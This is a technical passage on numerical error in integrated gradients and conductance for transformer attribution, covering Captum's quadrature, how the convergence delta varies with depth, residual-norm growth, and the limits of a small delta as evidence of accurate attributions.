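For a finite number of steps, Shrikumar and colleagues multiply each change in activation by the gradient at the later of the two points, while Captum uses the gradient at the earlier point. The quadrature method the user selects determines where the points lie, but Captum doesn't use the method's weights, so the result is always a left-endpoint rule. For the earlier example F = x₁x₂x₃, attributed to the features themselves, evenly spaced points at 0, 0.1, …, 1 give a total of 0.855, which is the left-endpoint result. The error therefore falls only at the 1/m rate of the endpoint rules, even with the default Gauss–Legendre setting.

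Gauss–Legendre points also never lie at 0 or 1. At the default of 50 steps, Captum uses 51 points for conductance. The first is at about α = 0.00055 and the last is equally close to 1, so the sum leaves out any change in activations before the first point or after the last. For a linear model, this loses only about 0.1% of the change in output. The loss is larger when the activations change sharply near a zero baseline. In the previous section's layer normalization example, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and a standard deviation of 1, 17% of the output's change occurs before the first point, so conductance measured just after the normalization would miss it. Among Captum's options, only the trapezoid points include both ends of the path.

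The deltas of Captum's two layer methods are hard to compare at the same step count because one method uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature on a straight line, while the other uses a left-endpoint rule on a curve with its ends missing.

More steps don't necessarily make the scores more useful, either. Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a digit classifier to their baseline values and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' conductances. Going from 10 to 100 steps changed the average error by only about 0.1%. The error also hardly changed when they replaced the integral with a single gradient, which suggests this small network was close to linear in this test.

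### Three sets of scores for the same activations

In an appendix, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare conductance with two variants that have become common in research on the inner workings of language models:

- **IG-activations** interpolates the activation itself and takes everything else from x. This is the same idea as layer integrated gradients, although the paper's formula moves one neuron at a time and Captum moves the whole layer.
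- **IG-inputs** interpolates the input, as conductance does. But it averages a neuron's gradient along the path first and then multiplies by the neuron's total change, instead of multiplying each gradient by the change at that step.

Arora and colleagues say conductance is arguably the most principled of the three. They describe the path integral in IG-inputs as misspecified, but say it is a reasonable approximation if the neuron's activation changes at a fairly constant rate.

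To illustrate the difference, suppose a layer has two neurons with activations y₁ = α and y₂ = α², where α is a single input feature that goes from 0 to 1, and let F = y₁y₂. The two neurons form a full cut, and the output changes by 1.

| Method, exact integral | y₁ | y₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Layer integrated gradients, both neurons together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
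| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

Conductance gives more credit to y₂ because y₂ rises mostly late, when y₁ is already large. The straight line doesn't reflect this timing, and it passes through (1/2, 1/2), a pair of activations that no value of the input feature produces. Sanyal and Ren's objection to straight lines between word embeddings applies here too. Conductance uses only activations that the model computes from points on the input path. For text, though, most of those points are themselves interpolated embeddings, so the objection still partly applies to conductance.

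The IG-inputs attributions sum to a value that differs from the total by 1/6, even though the cut is full and the integral is exact. Their δ would be −1/6 at best.

IG-inputs was better than IG-activations at finding important components, even though its attributions miss the total. Arora and colleagues list scores for Llama 3.1 from a benchmark that tests whether a method can find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour. Averaged over five tasks, IG-inputs scored 0.10 and IG-activations 0.16, where lower is better. Most of the gap came from two sets of school science questions. A method that uses one gradient and no path scored 0.08. The comparison did not include conductance, so we can't tell from these scores whether its more principled path would have helped.

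### Why totals from successive layers must not be added

At every full cut, the exact attributions sum to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′). Dhamdhere and colleagues call this layerwise conservation. Each layer divides the same change differently, so adding the totals of two layers counts it twice. Adding the totals of all 12 layers of BERT-base would give 12 times the change.

The toy model gives the same result if the attention output depends on the stream, with a = h/3. Before the attention block, the stream goes from 0 to 3 and each unit of h adds 4/3 to the output, so the stream's attribution is 4. After the block, the stream goes from 0 to 4 and its attribution is again 4. These two attributions shouldn't be added to get 8, because the first already includes the effect of h through the attention block. Adding the attention output's own attribution of 1 to the 4 from before the block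 would also count that effect twice.

The same total can be spread differently over positions and neurons from one full cut to the next. Captum's BERT tutorial computes conductances for each of the 12 layers and finds that the score of the question word "what" rises up to the ninth layer and then falls. This means that "what" has a larger share of the ninth layer's scores than of other layers' scores. It isn't evidence that the ninth layer contributes the most to the answer. The comparison of shares is also only approximate, because the tutorial divides each layer's token scores by their Euclidean norm.

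The same caution applies to neurons. Arora and colleagues build circuits by taking the neurons with the highest scores across all layers. This is a sensible way to choose candidates, and they check the result by replacing neuron activations with averages. But an early neuron often works by activating a later one, and both get credit for the same part of the output, so scores that add up to 90% of F(x) − F(x′) don't necessarily mean the circuit accounts for 90% of the change.

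Contributions from different layers can be added if they all belong to a single cut, such as the final residual stream of a model that normalizes before each block. The attribution to this stream multiplies the change in each coordinate by an average gradient. Since the stream is the sum of the embedding and every block's output, its attribution splits exactly into one part for each of these terms, and the parts sum to F(x) − F(x′). However, a block's part includes only what the block adds directly to the final stream, so an early block that affects the output entirely through later blocks gets almost no attribution.

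## Whether and why the delta grows with depth

A user can run layer integrated gradients after every block of a transformer and compare the deltas. There appear to be no published measurements that settle whether the deltas grow with depth. A plausible reason to expect growth is that the residual stream grows from layer to layer. This argument holds in one special case, where the path starts at zero and only a normalization remains before the output. In other cases, other effects weaken or reverse this effect of the residual stream.

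The claim that δ grows with depth is easiest to test at full cuts, where the exact total is F(x) − F(x′) at every depth. If δ is larger there after block 20 than after block 5, the difference must come from quadrature error or, in low precision, rounding. At other activations δ also includes the bypass term, so a trend could come from that term or from numerical error.

This assumes that the baseline activations are the ones the model computes from x′, as in Captum. Some methods instead set the activations of an inner layer to zero. If the integrals are exact, the attributions from these methods sum to F(x) minus the model's output with that layer at zero. In a model with bias terms, this output can differ from layer to layer, so a delta measured against a fixed F(x) − F(x′) can vary with depth even without integration error.

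### The argument from growing norms

The argument has four steps:

1. The norm of the residual stream grows with depth.
2. Normalization discards this scale.
3. On a path that starts at zero, the output therefore does most of its changing within a distance of about √ε/s of the baseline, where s is the standard deviation of the activation vector. The larger s is, the shorter this stretch becomes.
4. A fixed number of steps therefore misses more of the change at deeper layers.

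The earlier example of one normalization followed by a linear readout shows how strong the effect can be. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and 50 steps, the rules recover these shares of the change in output:

| s | √ε/s | Midpoint | Gauss–Legendre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0032 | 18.4% | 99.6% |
| 4.4 | 0.0007 | 1.1% | 105% |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 30 | 0.0001 | 0.02% | 8.6% |

Once the steep stretch is much narrower than the gap between points, the share of the change that the midpoint rule recovers falls as 1/s², so a norm ten times larger leaves about a hundredth of the share. Gauss–Legendre quadrature holds up to larger s, slightly overcounting the change at s = 4.4 and missing nearly half of it by s = 10. Getting within 5% at s = 10 takes about 2,500 steps with the midpoint rule and 32,000 with the right-endpoint rule, ten times as many as at s = 1.

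The toy example's table applies unchanged after the last block of a model that normalizes before each block, provided F is a logit and the path starts at zero. From there, the residual stream passes through only one normalization and one matrix to reach the logits. At earlier layers there are more blocks in between, and they matter a great deal.

### How much the norms grow

Norms do grow in most models that normalize before each block. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the average growth is about 4.5% per layer, and this compounds to a factor of about eight. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of interpretability, reports figures for newer models too:

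| Model | Growth over the analysed layers | Growth per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3× | 11.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5× | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4× | 32.6% |

The two columns are not fully consistent. At 11.1% per layer, the norm would take about 14 layers to grow by a factor of 4.3, but GPT-2 small has 12, so the rates are best taken as approximate. Qwen's rate also can't hold over all 36 of its layers, since that would multiply the norm by more than 25,000.

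How fast the norm can grow depends on where the model normalizes. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this using optimal control theory, treating depth as time. It shows that for models that normalize only before each block, the training problem itself does not keep the activations bounded. Adding weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, gives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of layers. The bound grows only linearly for models that also normalize each block's output before adding it to the stream, such as OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. Both bounds are upper limits, so the norm may grow more slowly in a real model, but Gemma's modest growth in the table is what one would expect from the linear bound.

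BERT differs because it normalizes the stream itself. Kan and colleagues note that layer normalization's output always lies on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on the learned rescaling. The norm can therefore vary a little between layers, but it can't keep growing with depth. Most of the published evidence on δ in language models comes from BERT and its relatives, and the first step of the argument doesn't hold for those models.

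It also fails in some recent designs that aim to control the norm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a residual connection that divides the running sum by the square root of the number of blocks added so far. If the block outputs are independent and equally large, this keeps the typical activation the same size at every depth. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) normalizes before each block and also normalizes the stream after each group of layers, which periodically resets the stream's scale.

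These growth rates may not apply along an integration path, because they come from activations that the model computes from real text, and most points on the path are artificial mixtures. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compared real activations with synthetic ones of matching means and variances in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. The real activations grew moderately from layer to layer. The synthetic ones shrank at many layers, and drifted back towards the usual growth only after passing through several more. Points on a straight line between two real activations aren't the same as these synthetic samples, but nobody has measured the growth there.

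### Normalization discards scale only on the way into a block

The second step of the argument is right about what each block receives. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), which follows unusually large activations through training, describes the size of the residual stream as having little effect on the forward pass but a significant effect on the backward pass. Doubling the vector hardly changes what the block computes, but it halves the gradient that passes back through the normalization.

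The residual stream keeps its scale because the block normalizes only the copy it reads. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that two streams with the same direction but different sizes get similar outputs from the next block, so adding the output changes the smaller stream much more relative to its size.

Apply this to a path from zero. At α = 0.1 the next block receives almost the same normalized vector as at α = 1 and adds almost the same output, but the stream it adds to is only a tenth as large. Ignoring the smaller changes in later blocks, the stream at the end of the network is roughly αh + v, where h is the activation at the chosen layer and v is everything later blocks add. Its direction keeps turning until αh outweighs v, which happens at around α = |v|/|h|. If v is perpendicular to h, this distance is

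$$\frac{|v|}{|h|} = \sqrt{R^2 - 1},$$

where R is the factor by which the norm grows between the chosen layer and the end. One block with growth of 4.5% is enough to spread the turning over about 0.3 of the path. With R = 4.3 the turning would take more than the whole path. Fifty points handle either case easily.

Large block outputs are also normal in these models. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) observes that a deep block has to produce a large output just to keep its influence on a stream that has already grown. The growing norms that the argument starts from therefore come with the large later outputs that soften the transition.

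Part of the change remains sharp, though. Close to the baseline, the later blocks switch from their outputs for a zero stream to their outputs for h within a distance of about √ε/s. Suppose this switch raises a logit by 3 and the gradual turning adds another 1. At s = 10, a midpoint rule with 50 points would capture the gradual increase of 1 but miss nearly all of the sharp increase of 3, so the relative delta would be about 75%. There is no general reason for the sharp share to increase with depth. When αh is tiny, even a small v makes up almost all of the vector that the final normalization receives, so the sharp part can be large at any layer.

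### When the baseline comes from a real text

The path starts at zero only if the baseline activations are zero. If the baseline consists of padding or mask tokens, its activations are those the model computes for these tokens, and their norms also grow with depth.

Let b and s now be the lengths of the baseline and input activations, after subtracting their means if the normalization does so, and let θ be the angle between them. As α increases, the vector h(α) on the line between them changes both length and direction. Apart from ε, normalization keeps only the direction, which turns at the rate

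$$\frac{d\varphi}{d\alpha} = \frac{b\,s\,\sin\theta}{|h(\alpha)|^2}.$$

If both activations become ten times longer, the numerator and denominator each grow by a factor of 100, so the rate stays the same. Norm growth that scales both ends equally therefore doesn't change how sharply the path turns.

The turning is fastest where the line passes closest to zero. When that point lies between the two ends, most of the turning takes place over a distance of about

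$$\frac{r\sin\theta}{1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta}, \qquad r = \frac{s}{b}.$$

This is the width given earlier for a nonzero baseline, without ε, written in terms of the angle and the ratio of the norms.

| Angle | Ratio of norms | Width of the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 150° | 1 | 0.13 |
| 175° | 1 | 0.02 |
| 90° | 10 | 0.10 |
| 90° | 100 | 0.01 |

With 50 evenly spaced steps, widths down to about 0.02 cause little error. For example, at a right angle with a ratio of 50, the midpoint rule is off by about 1% for a readout in the direction of the input activation. For δ to grow with depth through this mechanism, the two activations would have to become almost opposite, or one would have to become at least 50 times as large as the other.

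The two activations seem unlikely to be almost opposite, because in the OLMo examples that Finlayson and colleagues mapped, the regions around real activations are packed together in one hemisphere. A large ratio between their norms seems more plausible. A few positions can have enormous norms, and Finlayson and colleagues had to keep the start marker in their tests because removing it makes some models give the remaining token such a norm. If a baseline text has an enormous norm at a position where the real text has an ordinary one, the path will turn sharply near the ordinary activation. This would affect particular positions in particular texts, and wouldn't make the delta rise steadily over all layers.

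### Fewer nonlinear steps remain before the output

Cutting the network at a later layer can also reduce the delta, because fewer layers remain between the path and the output that could turn a gradual change into an abrupt one.

The most direct evidence comes from *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025). They took pairs of texts that differ only in the last token, interpolated between the two activations at that token, and fed each intermediate vector back into GPT-2 Large. The output changed fairly evenly along the path for some pairs, but for others it hardly changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then hardly changed again. They call the flat stretches plateaus.

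Interpolating at an earlier layer while always recording at the last one made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Adding layers between the interpolation and recording points had the same effect. With the number of layers in between held fixed, early layers sharpened the boundary more than late ones. These results suggest that quadrature should be hardest when interpolating near the input.

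The plateaus seem to come mainly from the feed-forward blocks. Fixing the attention outputs at their average over the path changed the curves only a little, but fixing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus. The plateaus also persisted, almost unchanged, in a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalization. That model was trained further after normalization was removed, so its feed-forward blocks may have taken over part of what normalization did. In the ordinary model, Shinkle and Heimersheim found a dip in the norm of the stream near the boundary, where normalization is more sensitive, as the formula for the turning rate predicts. But plateaus don't depend on this effect, since they also occur in the modified model.

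Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) report a similar pattern in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They find regions where small changes to an activation barely affect the output, separated by borders where the output is highly sensitive. The regions become more distinct with longer training and in larger models. If integration paths also cross sharper borders in larger models, a step count that is adequate for a small model could be too low for a larger one of the same type.

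In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues extended these results to current models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation around a circle centred on zero and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. The output changed slowly near real activations. On circles through two real activations, it changed quickly along a stretch between them, a "velocity barrier" that was absent for synthetic pairs. The height of this barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

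None of these experiments used the straight path of integrated gradients. Shinkle and Heimersheim interpolated the direction at a constant rate and adjusted the length separately. But the results should largely carry over, because a straight line between two activations passes through the same directions, in the same order, as the shorter arc of the circle through them. The next block's output depends almost entirely on direction, so a straight path crosses the same barrier, at a speed given by the turning rate above. After that block the two paths can differ more, because the size of the stream determines how much the block's output changes it.

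Finlayson and colleagues tried straight probes but gave them up. When a probe reached very large activation norms, the layers did little more than add a constant vector. This fits the earlier account of the path from zero, in which later blocks add nearly the same vector v along most of the line.

The middle of the path is also where Captum's default rule handles a sharp boundary least accurately. However, the plateau experiments measured how far the whole output vector moved. A single logit can change smoothly while the rest of the vector jumps, or the reverse, so these curves don't determine the size of δ.

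*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) provides older evidence from images. It gradually brightened 30 images from black and recorded the activations of Inception, a convolutional network. In the deepest layer shown, the activations were within a cosine distance of 0.01 of their final direction once the brightness passed 60%. This path runs through the input, so the result applies more directly to conductance and ordinary integrated gradients than to a path that starts inside the network.

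### Three cases where later means easier

The path from zero is the case that favours the original argument, but it has an opposing effect too. Llama-type models have no bias terms and their normalization has no learned shift, so a baseline of zero embeddings gives a baseline of zero activations at every depth.

Suppose one block lies between the cut and the final normalization, and that its output is A times its normalized input, turned in a new direction. Very close to zero, the normalized vector is 1/√ε times as large as the stream, or about 316 times with ε = 10⁻⁵. The final normalization therefore receives a vector that grows about 316 times faster than the stream at the cut when A = 1. The first rise in the output then happens over a distance of about

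$$\frac{\varepsilon}{A\,s} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{s}.$$

With A = s = 1, the distances are 0.00001 and 0.0032. Moving the cut past this block widens the steep stretch by a factor of 316, whereas 4.5% growth in the norm narrows it by only 4.5%. Real blocks aren't linear, and bias terms (as in GPT-2) stop this compounding because the next normalization no longer starts from zero. Even in Llama the difference might not show up, because if both stretches are too narrow for the chosen steps, the rule misses nearly all of the sharp change at either layer and δ is about the same.

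The last two full cuts in a network are a simpler example, and there the relative delta falls with depth. When F is a logit, s = 10 and the stream has a zero baseline, 50 midpoints miss 99.8% of the change at the cut just before the final normalization. At the cut just after it, only a matrix multiplication remains, so the gradient is constant and any rule whose weights sum to 1 is exact up to rounding error.

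Conductance behaves similarly. Its exact integrand is the same slope g′(α) at every full cut, so depth affects only the approximation. If everything after the layer is linear, as it is after the final normalization, the only errors in Captum's sum come from rounding and from the small pieces missing at the ends of the path.

### The bypass term need not grow either

The influence that bypasses a single block travels through the residual stream. That stream grows with depth, but the bypass term does not necessarily grow with it.

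A linear example shows why this doesn't follow. Three blocks each add half of their input to the stream, which starts at 8 and becomes 12, then 18, then 27. The output F is the final value, and the baseline is 0 throughout.

| Block | Adds | Effect on F per unit added | Total attribution | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.25 | 9 | −18 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 9 | −18 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 | −18 |

The last block adds more than twice as much as the first, but later blocks amplify what the first one adds by exactly enough to make up the difference. In general, if every block adds a fraction c of its input, each block's attribution is c/(1 + c) of the output, and the relative delta is 1/(1 + c) at every depth. With c = 0.045, as in GPT-2 XL's growth, the relative delta is about 96%.

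The result assumes that c is the same in every block, which means the stream grows exponentially. If the stream grows linearly, from 1 to 2 to 3, each block adds a smaller fraction than the one before, and the relative delta rises from 50% at the first block to about 97% at the thirtieth. So the bypass term can grow in this linear setting, but when the norm grows slowly rather than fast. In a real transformer, the blocks also interact through normalization and attention, and the bypass term can go up or down from one block to the next.

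### Methods that chain scores from layer to layer

Each delta so far comes from a separate integral, so an error at layer 5 doesn't enter the calculation at layer 6. But some methods combine the scores of successive modules or layers, and in those methods errors can accumulate even if each integral is reasonably accurate.

*LIG* (June 2026) does this within one layer of BERT-base. It divides the change in an attention head's output among the tokens, then divides the change in the layer's output among the heads, and multiplies the two sets of shares. Each set should sum to 1. If both sum to 1.05 instead, the products sum to about 1.10. Continuing the chain through all 24 attention and feed-forward modules of BERT-base, with the same error each time, would give 1.05²⁴, or about 3.2 times the correct total. The errors would partly cancel if some were positive and others negative.

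*LIG* never multiplies scores across layers. It also avoids the bypass term, because it holds the residual stream at its real value while varying the attention outputs, and compares the scores with the resulting change in output. The paper measures the Euclidean distance between the multiplied shares and a direct attribution for the whole layer, which averaged 0.214 in the best group of settings. At least part of this distance comes from multiplying shares, which assumes that credit passes through a nonlinear module proportionally. More integration steps can reduce quadrature error, but they can't make that assumption true.

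CA-LIG (Mersha and Kalita, *Explainable AI*, February 2026) chains layer attributions across the whole network. It computes layer integrated gradients at every block with 50 right-endpoint steps. It rescales the token scores, combines them with the gradients of the attention weights, and adds an identity matrix to represent the residual connection. It then rescales each row of the result and multiplies the matrices from all blocks together.

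The rescaling hides any convergence delta, because if every row sums to 1, so does every row of the product, however inaccurate the integrals were. The errors still affect how the credit is divided. Suppose a token should pass 90% of its credit directly to itself at each of 12 layers, but the computed figure is 85%. After 12 layers the direct share is 14% instead of 28%, though the row still sums to 1. Mersha and Kalita claim only approximate conservation. They report stable attribution trends at 25, 50 and 100 steps but give no deltas.

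They do plot relevance by layer for one sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing". Relevance is low in the first layers of BERT-base, reaches a local peak at layer 8, dips at layer 10 and is highest at layer 12. The curve shows scores after rescaling and mixing, so its rise doesn't show that the delta grows with depth.

Adding contributions is safer than multiplying them. *IG-Lens* runs one path through the hidden states of successive layers and adds up the contributions of the segments. If each segment had a numerical error, the errors would add, and the variant based on ordinary gradients has a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/m. The default estimator, described in the first section, has no such gap. In return for an exact sum, the method ignores everything a layer does through later blocks. Each segment passes only through the final normalization and the output matrix, so its gap wouldn't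 show how δ behaves for the full network.

Neither LIG nor CA-LIG reports δ by layer, and no published work appears to do so for BERT, GPT-type models or vision transformers. The curves in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* are plotted against the number of steps, not layer.

The closest evidence on whether the delta grows with depth is a layer-by-layer comparison in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). The paper tests how well several methods, one of them based on integrated gradients, find the components that matter in two Llama 3.2 models and Gemma-2-2B. All the methods scored worse in the top layers. The paper suggests that the methods may be less faithful there, or that the best and worst achievable scores may differ between layers. Quadrature error can't be the whole explanation, because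 methods that don't compute an integral also scored worse.

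## What a small delta does not show

A delta near zero does not show that every attribution is accurate or that the explanation matches what the model relies on, though users often draw these conclusions.

### Errors that cancel in the sum

Let e_i be the error in feature i's attribution, the computed value minus the exact one. If δ contains only quadrature error, it is the sum of these errors, and the triangle inequality gives

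$$|\delta| = \Big|\sum_i e_i\Big| \le \sum_i |e_i|.$$

The sum of the absolute values of the attribution errors is at least |δ|. The errors can be large even when δ is 0, because positive errors can cancel negative ones.

The following function shows how large the hidden errors can be:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 5\big[\sigma(100(x_1 - 0.15)) - \sigma(100(x_2 - 0.15))\big]$$

The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). On the straight path, the two features are always equal, so the bracket is zero and the output is α. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so any integration rule whose weights sum to 1 gives the exact total with any number of steps.

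The separate attributions are much harder to compute, because each contains five times the area under the narrow peak that ten right-endpoint steps mostly missed in the earlier sigmoid example.

| Right-endpoint steps | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.66 | −0.66 | 0 |
| 13 | 10.31 | −9.31 | 0 |
| 20 | 7.58 | −6.58 | 0 |
| 50 | 5.99 | −4.99 | 0 |
| Exact integral | 6 | −5 | 0 |

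With ten steps, each attribution is off by about 4.3, more than four times the whole change in output.

Normalization can cause the same kind of cancellation. Suppose a residual stream with two coordinates goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the output is h₁ plus the difference between the two normalized coordinates. As in Llama, the normalization divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, and ε is 10⁻⁵. The normalized coordinates stay equal along the path, so the output is again α and δ is 0 for any number of steps. But the gradient of the difference with respect to h₁ is 1/√(α² + ε), which is very large near the baseline. The exact attributions are 7.45 and −6.45, but fifty right-endpoint steps give 5.48 and −4.48.

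Both functions are artificial, but trained networks also have large gradients that offset each other, such as those Miglani and colleagues found on the flat part of the path in image classifiers. Errors in the resulting attributions would hardly affect δ. The measurements on BERT and RoBERTa can't show how common this is in language models, because they are measurements of the sum, where the errors cancel.

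### Comparing attributions at two step counts

A more direct check is to compute the attributions twice, with different numbers of steps, and compare them feature by feature. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) do this for a browser tool that explains the forecasts of weather and ocean models. Their test model is a graph neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead, not a language model. It has about 4.8 million input values, and the baseline sets each field to its climatological mean.

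Lucatelli and colleagues computed attributions with m and with 2m steps and measured the Pearson correlation between them, for 50 random forecasts and 50 forecasts with especially large errors. They also recorded the relative gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output. With four or more steps, the attributions correlated highly with those from twice as many steps. For the forecasts with large errors, the attributions from four steps summed to a median of 96% of the change in output, although the gap exceeded 5% for some. The tool therefore uses four steps by default, and they recommend eight for anyone who runs it locally on a GPU.

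Lucatelli and colleagues also examined two forecasts for Hurricane Laura in more detail. With 64 steps, the attributions accounted for 99.99% of the change in output, so the researchers treated them as the ground truth. An accurate total isn't enough to justify this, as the two-feature example shows. The stability of the attributions across step counts is better evidence. The maps for four and 64 steps looked very similar, although a few attributions were slightly smaller with four steps and two neighbouring entries in one ranking changed places.

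A model that needs only four steps must be close to linear along the path, so the result may not carry over to transformers whose gradients have narrow peaks. Comparing attributions at two step counts can also fail for those models. In the two-feature case, five and ten right-endpoint steps both give 1.66 and −0.66, agreeing as they did in the sigmoid example, but here δ is 0 for both, so neither check detects the problem. Pearson's correlation also ignores scale, so it stays at 1 if every attribution shrinks by half. δ would reveal that error unless the total is zero, so it makes sense to use both checks, again with step counts that aren't multiples of each other.

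### Scores that add up by construction

Subtracting δ/n from each of n feature attributions makes the delta zero, whatever errors the individual attributions contain. Some published methods guarantee an exact total in more principled ways, so a zero delta is not evidence that they have worked.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, set out to remove noise from attribution maps for images. Their method follows the same path as integrated gradients, or any other path, and measures how much the output changes from each point to the next. It then divides this observed change among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th point and g the gradient there, feature i receives

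$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,\Big(F\big(x^{(k+1)}\big) - F\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big).$$

The fractions sum to 1, so the credit for each step equals the observed change. Adding up the steps gives F(x) − F(x′) for any m. (The formula breaks down where the gradient is exactly zero, because it then divides by zero.)

The reason for squaring is geometric. To first order, the output changes only when the input moves along the gradient, so Yang and colleagues treat movement at right angles to it as noise. They replace the actual step with one along the gradient that changes the output by the same amount.

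IDGI also discards how far each feature changed from the baseline. Take F = x₁ − 2x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Only x₁ changes, and integrated gradients gives it the whole change of 1. The gradient is (1, −2), so IDGI gives x₁ a score of 0.2 and x₂ a score of 0.8. x₂ gets the higher score even though it didn't change and raising it would have lowered the output. The delta is zero for both methods. IDGI could likewise give credit to a special token whose embedding is the same in the input and the baseline.

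Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI gives up linearity, and say that numerical error was not their concern. Their case for it rests on experiments with 11 image classifiers, using 200 steps. They inserted pixels into a blank image in order of attribution and recorded how quickly the model's confidence returned. IDGI improved this insertion score for every classifier, for example from 0.348 to 0.478 for Inception-v3.

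Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the experiments on ten of the classifiers and mostly confirmed the results. They also varied the number of steps from 8 to 128 and found that this affected IDGI's scores on the quality tests more than those of the methods it builds on. They attribute this to the first-order approximation, which becomes less accurate as the points move further apart. δ is zero at both 8 and 128 steps, but the attributions at 8 steps may be much worse, so IDGI users can't rely on δ to choose the number of steps.

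*IG-Lens* (June 2026) adapts this idea to the layers of a language model. It takes the hidden state after each chosen layer and applies the model's final normalization, output matrix and softmax to it directly, as though the remaining blocks didn't exist. This gives a probability p for the predicted token at each layer. With layers L₁ to L_k and a baseline probability p₀, the layer contributions are

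$$(p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_k - p_{k-1}) = p_k - p_0.$$

Every intermediate probability is added once and subtracted once, so the total is exact. The steps within each segment cancel in the same way. *IG-Lens* reports that, on a small Llama model, the totals with 4 and 64 steps were identical to floating-point precision. The default version doesn't compute a gradient, and each layer's score is the difference between two direct readouts.

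The total also stays the same whichever layers are chosen, but the scores change. In an example about the capital of Vietnam, layer 12 receives 0.959 of the probability of the word "capital". Layer 12 is the first layer chosen, so its score covers everything between the baseline and layer 12. Including layer 6 would divide the 0.959 between layers 6 and 12.

Ignoring a layer's effects through later blocks can also distort the scores. Suppose layer 5 stores a fact in a form that the output matrix can't decode, and layer 20 turns it into a prediction. Layer 5 gets a score near zero and layer 20 gets nearly all the credit, even though the prediction would fail without layer 5. *IG-Lens* describes this as a tradeoff for exactness and recommends other tools for measuring a layer's total effect. It proposes testing its scores by removing layers and checking whether the effect on the prediction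 matches the scores, but it doesn't report any results.

### Different questions, equally small deltas

Even when the integral is exact for every feature, the attributions depend on the baseline. For F = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature an attribution of 1/2. With a baseline of (0, 1), x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0 because it doesn't change. In both cases the output rises from 0 to 1 and δ is 0, so δ can't show which baseline suits a user's question.

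The size of δ also does not depend on whether the inputs on the path resemble real inputs. In the normalization example, changing ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹² barely changes the model's output for an ordinary vector. But it makes the gradient close to the zero baseline much larger, and the exact attributions go from 7.45 and −6.45 to about 15.5 and −14.5. Both sets of attributions are complete, yet they are very different because the two models, which are practically identical on real inputs, differ in a tiny region around zero.

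Liu and colleagues looked for such effects in language models in *Jacobian Scopes*, first released in January 2026. In one example, Llama-3.2 predicts that a person is a "liberal", and the plain gradient at the input highlights the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients with a zero baseline instead gives large scores to the first few tokens. Along the path, the gradients near the baseline were large and almost entirely concentrated on the earliest positions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to attend heavily to the start of a text regardless of its content. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

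Using more steps wouldn't correct this, because the exact integral includes the same stretch of the path. A smaller δ would only mean that the sum reproduces the effects of that stretch more accurately.

### Integrated gradients against a single gradient

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the path makes the explanations worse, using six models and two tasks, with 1,000 texts per task. The tasks were to predict the last word of a story passage and the last word of an English translation from German. For each text, they ranked the tokens by score, replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% with zero vectors, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. A large fall suggests that the ranking found tokens the model relied on.

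The table gives the size of the fall for integrated gradients and for two methods that use only the gradient at the input. Higher numbers are better.

| Model | Story: integrated gradients | Story: gradient | Story: gradient × input | Translation: integrated gradients | Translation: gradient | Translation: gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
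| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.64 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

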